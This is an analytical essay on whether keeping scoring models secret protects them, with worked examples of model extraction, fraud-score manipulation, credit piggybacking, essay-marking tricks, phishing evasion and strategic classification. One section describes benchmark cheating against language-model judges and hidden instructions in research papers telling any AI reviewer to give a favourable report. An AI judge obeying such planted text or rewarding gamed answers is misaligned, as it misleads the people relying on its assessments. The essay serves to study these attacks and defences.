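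Slow feedback also protects a model. At one answer a month, the 41 queries that Tramèr and colleagues needed for an average logistic regression would take almost three and a half years, and the 2,050 needed with yes-or-no answers would take about 170 years. For equation solving, many people could submit queries prepared in advance, all at once. Bisection is slower because each query depends on the last answer, and an update to the formula partway through would spoil the search.

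Query limits work only if the company knows who is asking, because an outsider who can open a hundred accounts gets a hundred times the allowance. Carlini and colleagues note that preventing this would require a provider to track queries across all its users, which creates privacy risks. Checking each applicant's identity makes extra accounts much harder to open. But it does little to stop a business customer from copying the model, since the company already knows who the customer is and the customer's ordinary work requires large numbers of scores.

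Hidden features can prevent even a customer with unlimited queries from copying a model. Amazon hid how its model transformed data, but Tramèr and colleagues worked out the transformation because they controlled all the inputs. With Sift's pooled data, a shop doesn't control or even see all the data behind the score it receives. Suppose the fraud formula had a fourth feature that added 2.0 to the log-odds if another shop had reported the card. The same free trial from a new account would score 12% with a clean card and 50% with a reported one. An engineer who tested only clean cards would recover the other three weights correctly, but her copy would also give the reported card 12%. To correct it, she would need to know which cards other shops had reported, and no number of queries about her own customers would give her the full list.

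## How are scores manipulated?

Many people who game a score don't try to copy the model, because copying takes effort. Some rely on common knowledge about what counts, and others try several inputs and keep whatever works. A manipulator with more skill or patience can build a surrogate model and practise on it before approaching the real one. Better knowledge of the model lets a manipulator get the same result with less effort, so secrecy helps only to the extent that it makes manipulation harder.

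### The cheapest change

The fraud formula from the previous section, −2.0 + 0.8*a* − 1.5*b* + 0.4*c*, gives the log-odds that an order is fraudulent, where *a* is the number of failed payment attempts, *b* is the account's age in years, and *c* is the order's value in hundreds of dollars. The shop blocks any order with log-odds of zero or above. A thief with a stolen card tries to place a $375 order from a new account with one failed attempt. The log-odds are −2.0 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 0.3, so the shop blocks the order. To get it through, he has to lower the log-odds by more than 0.3.

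Suppose that avoiding a failed attempt costs the fraudster 2 units of money and trouble, because he has to buy card details that someone has already checked, and that each $100 he takes off the order costs him 0.5. To lower his score by the required 0.3, he could avoid 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 of a failed attempt, at a cost of 0.75, or cut the order by 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 of $100, which is $75, at a cost of 0.375. Cutting the order costs half as much, even though a failed attempt has twice the weight of $100. The real gap is wider, because he can't avoid a fraction of a failed attempt, and avoiding a whole one would cost him 2.

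In general, closing a score gap of *g* by changing a feature with weight *w* costs *kg*/|*w*|, where *k* is the cost of changing the feature by one unit, so a manipulator looks for the feature with the lowest *k*/|*w*|. The thief already knows *k*, even if the company hides *w*. With these costs, he would choose the smaller order as long as he believed that $100 affects the score more than a quarter as much as a failed attempt does, and he can be right about that without knowing either weight.

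He can't work out when to stop cutting the order, so to be safe he might cut it to $200, at a cost of 0.875. Secrecy would then have more than doubled his cost, but the order would still go through.

Account age is harder for him to manipulate, whether or not he knows its weight. He needs only 0.2 years of it, about ten weeks, but the cardholder may well cancel the card before then.

### Renting a credit history

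American credit card holders can name other people as authorised users, who may spend on the account without being liable for the debt. The account's whole history, including the years before the authorised user joined, then appears on that person's credit file. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) reports that companies began selling this as a service in 2007. A borrower with a poor record paid a fee, and the company found a stranger with a good account who would add the borrower's name for a share of the fee. The borrower never received a card or the account number. People call the practice piggybacking.

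Avery and his co-authors, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated how much an old account in good standing could raise a borrower's score. They added to each of 232,467 credit records an imaginary account opened in 1987, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments. They recalculated everyone's score on a scale of 0 to 100, on which a score of 25 means a quarter of people score that or less. The average gain was 6.9 points. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained an average of 22.4 points, from a starting average of 37.9. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the riskiest group, moved up into the next band.

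Piggybacking did much less for people who had recently missed payments. Only 7.9% of subprime borrowers with at least two delinquencies in the past two years moved up a band. Piggybacking therefore worked best for people with little credit history, since one excellent account affects a short file more than a long one.

Score makers could not simply delete the rented accounts. A federal rule requires lenders to consider accounts that an applicant shares with a spouse, even if the applicant is only an authorised user, and credit files generally didn't show who was married to whom. Fair Isaac, which had treated authorised users like account holders, responded by giving authorised-user accounts less weight in the FICO score. VantageScore excluded them altogether.

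Leaving out authorised-user accounts barely reduced the accuracy of the economists' model. A standard measure of how well it separated good borrowers from bad ones fell from 57.1 to 57.0. However, the data came from 2003 and 2004, before the rental companies appeared, so the small drop reflects the value of mostly genuine authorised-user accounts and doesn't measure the harm done by rented ones. Excluding the accounts mainly hurt authorised users with few accounts of their own, whose scores dropped by an average of 5.2 points.

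Secret weights would not have prevented any of this, and FICO's were already secret. The companies needed to know only that old accounts with good payment records raise a score, and that a new authorised user inherits the account's history. *What Is Credit Card Piggybacking?*, an undated guide from the credit bureau Experian, says that no law forbids paying for authorised-user status but warns that a lender could treat a loan obtained with an artificially inflated score as fraud.

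### Essays for a machine

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate schools, has a program called e-rater that marks essays by measuring features of the writing and combining them in a linear formula. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) tested the program by inviting specialists in writing, linguistics, testing and software to submit essays that they expected it to score too high or too low. Human readers also marked the essays.

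Inflating a mark from e-rater, ETS's essay-marking program, was easier than deflating one in a study by ETS itself, according to a summary in NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*. NCTE is an association of English teachers that opposes machine marking. Some essays that repeated whole paragraphs got the top mark of 6 from e-rater and very low marks from people. So did essays that borrowed key phrases from the question and agreed with it, when the task was to analyse it. Essays with frequent literary allusions and subtle transitions between ideas, which human readers valued, could get too low a mark. Two human readers agreed to within one point 92% of the time, but e-rater and the readers did so only 65% of the time.

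ETS responded by changing the program to flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them straight to human markers, as Powers and colleagues reported in a 2014 follow-up.

BABEL, a program released in 2014, turns a few keywords into grammatical but nonsensical essays full of long, rare words. Nineteen pairs of its essays, submitted to ETS's online practice service, all scored between 4 and 6 on the six-point scale. ETS then built a detector for such essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) report in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that it separated BABEL essays from genuine ones without error. It flagged 76 of 434,656 essays from real tests, and human experts had already given all 76 the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score.

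This is a developer's account of its own product, and the detector learned to recognise the output of only one program. Cahill and colleagues concede that students are unlikely to write anything so incoherent in an exam, and that developers will almost certainly fail to foresee every trick. A student is more likely to memorise something in advance. In an earlier experiment they describe, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, as a candidate with a memorised list might, and between 80% and 90% of the marks didn't change. Memorised templates can also get past human markers, who may mistake one for original writing until they have seen nearly the same wording several times.

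ETS publishes the names of e-rater's features, which include grammar, organisation, sentence variety and vocabulary sophistication. Hiding the weights would not have stopped the 2001 essays or BABEL. They succeeded because the formula lacked checks, such as whether paragraphs repeated each other or sentences made sense. A writer can exploit a missing check without knowing any of the weights.

### When the judge is a language model

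Since about 2023, developers have often used one language model to grade another's answers, because this is faster and cheaper than paying people. High scores on these benchmarks help advertise new models, so developers have a reason to inflate them. Benchmark operators knew early on that longer answers and certain styles could raise scores, and they adjusted their scoring to compensate.

The adjustments didn't stop a much cruder trick. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports how often the judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, it won 86.5% of comparisons after the correction for length. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. These results were top-ranked at the time. The judges were language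 models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would behave, and a person who read the responses would have noticed the fraud at once. But Zheng and colleagues warn that a cheat could use a language model to write less conspicuous responses, and they call on benchmark operators to develop defences.

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is judging as one stream of text, so the material can contain instructions too. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden messages in 17 research papers posted online before peer review. The messages were instructions to any AI reviewer to give a favourable report, written in white text or tiny type that a human reader would miss. One author defended them as a trap for lazy reviewers who broke the rules by handing their work to a chatbot. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning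 conference, called the practice scientific misconduct.

Keeping the weights secret would not have prevented either trick. The benchmark judge was a version of GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has never published. The researchers who hid messages in their papers could not know which model a reviewer would use, if any, and wrote a plain request that most language models would understand. In the fraud example, a thief has to move a number across a threshold, but a hidden instruction tries to bypass the assessment altogether, so how the judge would have weighted a paper's merits hardly matters.

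### Trial and error

Someone who can submit inputs and see the results can find out by testing how far to go. The thief could lower the value of his order a little at a time until the shop accepts it, but this gets harder if the shop counts blocked orders as failed payment attempts. The blocked $375 order would then bring his total to two and lower the cut-off for his account from $300 to $100. After another blocked order, the shop would refuse everything from that account, and he would have to start again with a new account and probably a new card.

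A manipulator who can make many attempts may automate the search for a better score. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker might make random changes to a file, keep the version that best evades detection, and repeat the process from that version. This method doesn't require knowledge of the detector's weights, but it wastes attempts on changes that make no difference.

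Published success rates for such searches may be too high. Earlier studies reported fooling image classifiers more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu (2025) attacked commercial online services directly and found the methods less effective. Wu attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

Repeated attempts are also easy to notice. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a critical 2024 review of this research, argues that an attacker's probing looks so unlike ordinary use that simple monitoring can stop some attacks before they begin, though perhaps not in every application. The review criticizes researchers for studying the model in isolation from the system around it. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, and the early ones are meant to stop attacks that rely on large numbers of queries.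 Because the filter combines results from these layers and its decision isn't immediate, a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message made the difference.

### Practising on a copy

A company can't see an attacker practicing on a surrogate model. An input tuned until it fools the surrogate may also fool the original, which researchers call transfer. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Aided Visualizations* (2024) explains that, for image-recognition models, gradients help an attacker find an effective change quickly, and an attacker who can't get them from the original can use the surrogate's.

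Transfer works to the extent that the copy and the original agree about the input. Suppose the thief's copy of the fraud formula is right except for the weight on order value, which is 0.35 instead of 0.40. For an account with one failed attempt, the copy places the cut-off at about $343. He submits an order for $340, which the copy accepts, but the original gives it log-odds of 0.16 and blocks it.

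He can allow for such errors by leaving a margin. If he lowers the order until the copy gives log-odds of −0.3, he gets to $257. The original gives that order log-odds of about −0.17, and the shop accepts it. The reduction costs him 0.59, compared with 0.375 for someone who knows the formula exactly and 0.875 for the cautious guess of $200. So a rough copy is still useful if its errors are smaller than the margin he can leave.

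No reasonable margin helps if the copy lacks an important feature, such as the hidden one from the previous section that added 2.0 if another shop had reported the card. With such a card, the $257 order would score about 1.83, and the shop would block it. The copy could match the original on almost every honest order and still be wrong about the cards a thief is most likely to use.

In 2019, researchers copied the model behind an email filter sold by Proofpoint, a security company. The filter gives each incoming message a spam score, and it recorded the scores in the messages' headers, the technical information that most readers never see. The researchers collected enough of these scores to train their copy. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the entry in the American government's public catalogue of software flaws, states that an attacker could use such a copy to learn how to write messages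 that receive better scores.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low severity. The company argued that the exposed number was an interim score that the filter does not use directly to block spam, and that Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes. It said most customers also run a newer engine that adjusts its scoring in real time for each recipient. It also said customers could remove the scores from the headers without making the filter less effective.

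Proofpoint has good reason to play down a flaw in its product, but its objections are relevant to whether a message tuned to a copied score would also get past the real system. If the copied score is only one part of the final decision, the message may still fail on the rest. The point about updates is harder to judge, because frequent new rules make a copy obsolete only if they change the patterns it has learned, and Proofpoint does not say how much usually changes. Proofpoint also does not mention any criminal who used the method.

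Proofpoint kept its weights secret, but that didn't stop the researchers. Hiding the scores too would have made the job much harder, because an outsider could then have learned only from whether messages arrived. This is the only one of these cases in which more secrecy would clearly have helped, and Proofpoint could have hidden the scores with almost no disadvantage to its customers.

### What real attackers do

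Most academic work on fooling models studies inputs that are carefully optimised against the model itself or a copy of it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that people who attack such systems for gain mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff therefore pay little attention to the academic attacks. Part of their evidence was that they found no real incident caused by an optimised input in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI.

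Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing sites, which imitate a bank or other trusted business to steal passwords. In July 2022 the model was unsure about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. They examined a small number of the others by hand and found tricks that had been known for decades. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which puts this sample at 100 pages, lists cropping, masking and stretching a company's logo among the tricks. *Lessons*, written by testers who attack AI products to find their weaknesses, reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better.

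Similar evidence comes from a 2021 contest in which entrants had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit its solution, and the winners were the last. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that research that measures the effort of an attack in queries leaves out the attacker's time.

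The sample of phishing pages is limited, however, to pages about which the detector was unsure. A well-optimised page would have looked harmless to the detector, and nobody would have sent it to an expert for review. The incident database is also incomplete, because people can report only what they notice. In their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

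Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied messages that got past every filter at five companies over ten months and were caught only when recipients reported them. Most belonged to small, infrequent campaigns, so automated systems had seen few examples of them. The attackers had usually registered their web addresses long before sending anything. Both findings suggest that the attackers relied more on patience and a low profile than on mathematics. However, the sample would miss messages that fooled the recipients as well as the filters.

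The largest set of evidence comes from *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They ran detectors on about 451,000 real phishing sites and reviewed 6,000 of the failures by hand. Among the four detectors that rely on logos, visible changes accounted for 35% to 76% of the failures. Phishers had removed the logo, changed its colours, added text or put a pop-up window in front of it. These figures may overstate deliberate evasion, since they include pages whose logos failed to match only because the detector's reference images were out of date.

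Ji and colleagues also compared simple tricks with calculated ones. Phishpedia, one of the logo-based detectors, caught 68% of test pages with misspelled web addresses. It caught 11% when the researchers removed the logos and 18% when they changed the colours. When they made small calculated changes to the logo's pixels, of the kind that academic papers propose, it caught between 53% and 62%. A thief who wanted only to beat Phishpedia would therefore delete the logo. But a page without a logo may fool fewer victims, which gives him some reason to prefer a change that people can't see.

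Some of the missed pages did look almost identical to the real ones. Of 206 such pages that Phishpedia missed, 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and its detection threshold of 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may be tuning pages to stay under the threshold. That is possible, but the scores are weak evidence for it, because any page that closely resembles a real one and still escapes detection will tend to score somewhat below the threshold, whether or not anyone planned it. The detectors were also research models that the attackers may never have encountered.

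*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that watch computer networks for intruders, says there is still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this, so this is more a restatement than the result of a new search. It also argues that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which need neither knowledge of the model nor any queries.

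The evidence suggests that low-effort guesses are common and often succeed, while optimised attacks outside research are either rare or hard to detect. Nearly all of this evidence concerns phishing, spam and network intrusion, and much less is known about people who manipulate credit scores or search rankings.

Cost may explain the pattern. In the fraud example, knowing the exact formula saves the thief 0.5 units per order compared with the cautious guess. If building an exact copy cost him 20 units, he would need 40 successful orders to recover the cost, and the formula might be updated before then. A gang that places thousands of orders could recover it quickly. The gang would also have more reason to build a copy if the shop learned to catch the cheap guesses.

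## Does the principle against security through obscurity apply to scoring models?

Secret weights did not stop people from renting credit histories, feeding nonsense essays to a marking program or deleting logos from phishing pages. Security engineers have warned for more than a century against relying on a secret design, but their warning comes from cryptography. A scoring algorithm's secrets are harder to keep than a cipher's, and it is harder to build a scoring algorithm that works well without secrets.

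### What Kerckhoffs asked for

The principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which lists six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders could use indefinitely. The second is that the cipher "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble" (translation from Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, 2023).

Kerckhoffs explained that he meant the secrecy of the tables, code books and machines. Everyone who sends messages needs these, so the army might lose them in any battle. He did not mean the key, the short piece of information that sets up the cipher for particular correspondents. His third requirement was that correspondents be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who quote the second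 requirement often forget about replacing the key.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon later built the same idea into the theory of ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He admitted that codebreakers often don't know it, but he thought the assumption was safe because it was pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because designers must expect an enemy to find out their system eventually. He also suggested treating an unknown design as part of the key. If a codebreaker has to consider three possible types of cipher, the search takes about three times as long, so hiding the design has some value, though in this case very little.

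*Guide to General Server Security* (Scarfone, Jansen and Tracy, 2008), written for NIST, the American government's standards institute, gives much the same advice: "System security should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components". The guide is about computer servers, so applying this advice to scoring models extends it beyond its original subject.

These statements rule out depending on a design's secrecy, but they do not require the design to be public, as people often assume. NIST's guide tells administrators to remove the manufacturer's documentation from a server and, where possible, to rename well-known default accounts. Both steps hide something from an attacker. They are consistent with the principle because the guide also calls for several layers of defence, so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system.

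Kerckhoffs wanted the army to give up secret methods and accept only a cipher that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. This was partly because officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer of the mistakes that expose keys. He was arguing that openness helps people find and avoid errors, which goes further than the principle named after him.

### Why a key makes a good secret

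A key is short, random and easy to replace. A common length today is 128 bits, or 128 zeros and ones. A computer that tried a trillion keys every second would need around ten billion billion years to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys of that length. Because the key is random, knowing who wrote the message or what it is about doesn't help an attacker guess the key. If the key leaks, the correspondents can generate another at once, and knowing the old one doesn't help anyone guess the new one.

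In theory, even a key can leak through normal use. Shannon showed that an enemy's uncertainty about the key never increases as more text is intercepted, and with most ciphers it eventually falls until only one solution fits. For a simple substitution cipher, which always replaces a given letter with the same other letter, he put that point at about 30 letters of English. Modern ciphers are safe in practice because finding the one key that fits would take an impossible amount of work. A nearly correct key doesn't help, since one wrong digit turns the message into gibberish.

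A scoring formula can contain more secret information than a key and still be much easier to discover. Suppose it has 20 weights, each of which could take any of 1,000 values. Each weight then contains about 10 bits of information, so the formula contains about 200. But an outsider can work out the weights one at a time, and approximate weights are nearly as useful as exact ones. The card thief in the earlier example got his order accepted with a rough copy of the fraud formula because he left a margin for error.

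### How a scoring rule loses its secrecy

The argument against relying on a secret scoring rule has three premises: each result reveals something about the rule, the owner can't easily replace the rule, and outsiders can guess much of it from what it is meant to predict. If all three are true, the rule becomes less secret as it is used, and a company that depends on that secrecy becomes less safe over time. Credit scores, spam filters and search rankings meet these conditions to different degrees.

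How much each answer reveals depends partly on its form. A simple calculation gives the most information one answer could reveal to an outsider, and therefore the fewest answers that could identify the 200-bit formula.

| Answer | Most it can reveal | Fewest answers for 200 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Message delivered or blocked | 1 bit | 200 |
| Credit score between 300 and 850 | 9.1 bits | 22 |
| Order of ten search results | 21.8 bits | 10 |

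Real attacks generally need more answers, because most answers are partly predictable and outsiders can't always choose the inputs. This matters most for credit scores, because a borrower, unlike a lender, sees only her own score. A spammer can usually open an account with a mail service and send himself as many test messages as its limits allow. Search results are the most exposed, because anyone can look up any phrase and read the pages that rank highest. But a page's rank may depend partly on data that outsiders can't see.

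Some rules are also harder to replace than others. A new credit score is expensive to introduce because lenders have to test it and reset their thresholds. The owner of a spam filter can change it without asking anyone, and Proofpoint says it updates its spam rules every five minutes. A search company can also change its ranking at any time, though each change may push honest websites lower in the results.

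Even when a scoring rule is easy to replace, replacing it protects less than changing a cipher key. Someone who stole the old key has to start again, but a new scoring rule still has to predict the same thing as the old one, so knowledge of the old rule remains useful. The invented lender's formula was 700 − 40 × (late payments) − 2 × (percentage of card limit in use) + 3 × (account age in years), with a threshold of 640. A borrower with one late payment and a ten-year-old account could pass by using no more than 25% of her limit. Suppose the lender changes the first two weights to −45 and −2.2. She now scores 630 at 25% and is refused, but at 20% she scores 641 and is approved. On a $5,000 limit, the difference is $250. If she can spare that much, she can pay it off in advance and pass under either formula.

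The old and new formulas resemble each other, and outsiders can guess them, because formulas for the same task have to share some features. Any sensible credit score will penalise missed payments, and VantageScore publishes the categories that its model uses. A spammer knows that a filter will treat messages resembling earlier spam as suspicious, and a website owner knows that a search engine will favour pages about the topic of the search. Outsiders can work out from this what to change but not by how much. They also miss unexpected features, such as the report from another shop that made a stolen card much easier to catch in the fraud example.

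How long secrecy protects a scoring rule depends on how quickly outsiders learn it and how often its owner changes it. If a spam filter is updated every five minutes, a spammer who sends one test message a second gets 300 answers between updates. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 yes-or-no answers to copy an average logistic regression, so a filter of that kind would be safe if every update replaced the whole formula. But real updates probably keep much of the old rule, so the spammer could still use some of what he had learned. If the filter showed its scores, as Proofpoint's did, he might need only 41 answers, which he could get in less than a minute.

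A credit-scoring formula may stay in use for years, but an individual borrower learns very little about it in that time. The argument against security through obscurity therefore works well against a company that relies on secrecy to control its business customers, but less well against one that mainly wants to keep borrowers from knowing the exact weights.

### When hiding a defence helps

The American law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why computer scientists distrust secrecy while soldiers rely on it. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he argued that disclosing a defence can help both attackers and defenders, and that the right policy depends on which side it helps more.

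Secrecy is most useful, on Swire's account, when it works well against a first attack and there are few attacks. It also helps if attackers learn little from each attempt, don't share what they learn, and face a different defence the next time. A pit hidden under leaves may stop the first soldier who walks into it, but it won't stop another who saw him fall unless the defenders have dug a new pit elsewhere. Swire thought secrecy was least useful for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption, which attackers can probe repeatedly while sharing their results.

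By these tests, spam filters and search rankings look like poor candidates for secrecy. They face huge numbers of attempts, and people who learn a trick can sell it or post it online. The main reason to hide their rules is that their owners can change them quickly. Tax audit selection is a much better candidate, because taxpayers learn little from each return. Credit scoring falls in between. Individual borrowers learn slowly, but the companies that rented out credit histories could discover one good trick and sell it to thousands of people.

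Disclosure also helps the defenders of a score less than it helps the defenders of ordinary software. When researchers publish a flaw in a widely used program, its users can install a fix or turn off the affected part. Only the owner of a scoring algorithm can change it, so publication helps the defence mainly if outsiders report weaknesses and the owner acts on them. The full version of *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* cites a similar warning from the security expert Bruce Schneier that publishing a program's code improves its security only if people study the code and the developers fix bugs promptly.

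Secrecy can prevent reports of flaws altogether. Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* that hiding weaknesses makes repairs less likely and attacks more likely. They observed that attackers share what they find to gain status, while security professionals who keep quiet prevent other defenders from looking for solutions. A ban on reverse engineering can make this worse because it discourages researchers who would report a flaw but has little effect on thieves who intend to use it.

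A company can avoid some of this damage without publishing its model, as ETS did when it invited specialists to trick its essay-marking program. But this works only as long as the company keeps inviting people who want to prove it wrong.

### The missing alternative

The best reply to the argument against secret scoring is that cryptographers can publish their designs because they have better protection than keeping them secret. NIST holds competitions for new ciphers in which every candidate must be fully published, and researchers around the world try to break them. A company can then use a cipher that has survived this scrutiny and keep only the key secret, but it can't get a credit or fraud model that has been tested as thoroughly.

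Vassilev, a computer scientist at NIST, said in a presentation that AI algorithms have no "information-theoretic security guarantees", meaning guarantees that hold no matter how much computing power an attacker has. SecurityWeek quoted him as saying that theoretical problems with securing these algorithms remain unsolved.

Scoring models and ciphers with short keys both lack a guarantee of security, so that alone doesn't distinguish them. Shannon showed that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. People trust ciphers with shorter keys because skilled attackers have tried for years to break them and failed. Scoring models have a much worse record, since simple tricks have fooled spam filters, phishing detectors and language-model judges. Some scores may be robust because their features are hard to fake, but there is no general method for making useful scores safe to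 publish.

*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) examines what the history of computer security implies for companies that keep their AI systems closed. Hall, Mundahl and Park generally favour openness, but concede that the intuition behind hiding a system is "in a technical sense correct", since an attacker must first work out how the system operates. They object to making secrecy the main protection because, they argue, it gives a false sense of security and tends to produce weaker designs over time.

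But they also identify a problem that has no good parallel in security. Disclosing the measure a system uses can make it less useful, because people start to game the measure. A sound cipher remains secure after everyone learns how it works, but if a search engine revealed how much weight it gave to a particular phrase, people would soon add that phrase to irrelevant pages. This difference is the main reason not to apply Kerckhoffs's principle unchanged to scoring.

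Openness may still be useful even if it doesn't lead to a stronger model. Hall and colleagues describe how organisations once released data they believed was anonymous, including records from AOL and Netflix. Researchers showed that people in the data could be identified, and that none of the available techniques gave perfect anonymity. Organisations now seem more cautious about releasing such data. Open testing could similarly show a scoring model's buyers how far they can trust it, even if nobody knows how to fix every weakness.

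### What delay is worth

Secrecy that eventually fails can still be worth having if most attackers are unskilled. Suppose 1,000 people would exploit a gap in a shop's fraud rule if they knew about it, but only ten could find it themselves. If the shop publishes the rule, all 1,000 can use the gap the same day. If it doesn't, only the ten can use it until one of them tells the others. If that takes a month, the shop may have time to notice the ten and close the gap.

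Kerckhoffs disagreed with a similar argument from some experts of his time, who thought that a military cipher needed to resist an enemy for only three or four hours because orders soon went out of date. He answered that some messages stayed important for much longer and, more seriously, that an enemy who solved one message could immediately read every later one written with the same key. He also thought that changing keys frequently would be impractical in a long campaign. A scoring rule has the same weakness, since anyone who works it out can exploit it on every later application until the rule changes.

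Delay helps a shop in a way that it didn't help a besieged army, because a stolen card is useful only until the cardholder cancels it. A thief who spends a week learning the shop's rule may find that the card no longer works. Delay does much less to deter a seller trying to improve her search ranking, because her product will still be for sale next month.

Extra effort can also stop criminals who make only a small profit. In the earlier fraud example, $100 of goods was worth 0.5 units to the thief. If he knew the formula, he could order just under $300 of goods, worth almost 1.5. If he had to guess, he would order only $200 to be safe, worth 1.0. With a stolen card that cost him 1.2, he would make nearly 0.3 if he knew the formula but lose 0.2 if he had to guess, so secrecy would stop him. With a card that cost 0.5, he would profit either way. This fits NIST's advice that breaking a system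 should take more work than the result is worth to the attacker.

### What people could do with a published rule

The value of hiding a rule also depends on what people could do if they knew it. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), a law article by Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, challenges the claim that disclosure usually leads to gaming. It considers how closely the features a model uses are tied to the quality it is meant to measure, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions.

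Late payments are closely tied to whether someone pays debts on time, so a lender has no reason to complain if a borrower learns how much they count and starts paying promptly. Her card balance on the reporting day is much easier to change, and a lower balance can mislead the lender if she paid it down with money borrowed for only a week, as one of the borrowers described earlier did.

Cofone and Strandburg conclude that gaming is possible in a narrower range of cases than companies suggest, and that useful forms of disclosure are often possible. For example, a lender could reveal the weight it gives late payments but hide exactly how it detects temporary transfers. Their analysis is legal and conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often gaming happens. Companies should also consider whether people already know how to game the model, because secrecy can't protect information that has been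 on a forum for years.

Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky give more weight to the case for secrecy in *The Algorithm Game* (2018). They describe scoring as a continuing contest in which people change their behaviour to get a better result and the owner changes the algorithm in response. A law that requires disclosure informs the public, but it also affects this contest. It may make scores less accurate, or benefit people with the time and money to exploit the scoring rule at the expense of those without them.

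But secrecy can be unfair in much the same way. A borrower who can pay an adviser or knows someone at a bank may learn more about a secret formula than other applicants, and publishing it would remove part of that advantage. Bambauer and Zarsky accept that gaming and the laws that affect it have mixed consequences for accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal freedom. Their argument supports keeping some details secret when disclosure would do identifiable harm, but it doesn't justify hiding everything. Secrecy also doesn't always make a rule more accurate, and in some formal models hiding the rule leads to worse decisions.

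A company that keeps its scoring formula secret can still apply Kerckhoffs's principle when designing it, by estimating how much worse the score would perform if everyone knew the formula. Secrecy is useful extra protection if disclosure would lead to only a few more bad loans a year. But if disclosure would make the score worthless, the company is relying on a secret that its customers may be able to work out from the scores it sells them.

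## Can hiding the rule make the scores worse?

A hidden rule confuses qualified applicants as well as unqualified ones. If a firm sets its standard expecting everyone to make some effort to pass, a qualified applicant who misjudges the standard may fail. Whether a firm should publish its rule depends on what people can find out about it and how they respond. Researchers who make different assumptions about this have reached different conclusions.

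Their field is called strategic classification. It studies decision rules whose subjects change their features, at a cost, to get a better decision.

### A game between a firm and its applicants

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that wants to admit children who will do well. The number of books in the parents' home is a good predictor of a child's success, so the school could use it in its admission rule. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who knew the rule could fill the attic with unread books.

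Hardt and colleagues describe this as a game with two moves. First the firm publishes a rule *f*, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Then each person, who starts with features *x*, chooses the features *y* that give the highest value of

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

where *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing *x* into *y*. For a family with 50 books that wants to have 100, it is the price of 50 more. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so nobody pays more than 2 to do it, and people who already pass change nothing. The firm wants its decisions to be right about people as they were before they changed anything, since unread books don't improve a student.

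Because the firm knows the costs and knows that people have seen the rule, it can predict who will respond and design the rule to allow for that. A rule designed to stay accurate after people respond to it is called strategy-robust. Hardt and colleagues show that a firm can quickly calculate a nearly optimal one for some kinds of cost, including the cost of books. For costs in general, the calculation may be too slow to be practical.

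They doubt that secrecy can last, and they hope a published rule designed to withstand gaming can do about as well as a secret one. But they accept that a firm may need secrecy in some cases.

### One threshold and several guesses

An invented example shows what can go wrong when people have to guess the rule. Suppose 1,000 applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those with 5 or more are qualified. Each applicant is willing to raise their score by up to 2 points, using one unit of resources per point. Raising the score doesn't make them better qualified.

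If the firm publishes a threshold of 5, everyone who starts at 3 or above can reach it, so the firm accepts 200 unqualified people. If it publishes a threshold of 7, only applicants who start at 5 or above can reach it, so the firm sorts all 1,000 applicants correctly. However, the 200 who start between 5 and 7 have to raise their scores by an average of one point to be accepted.

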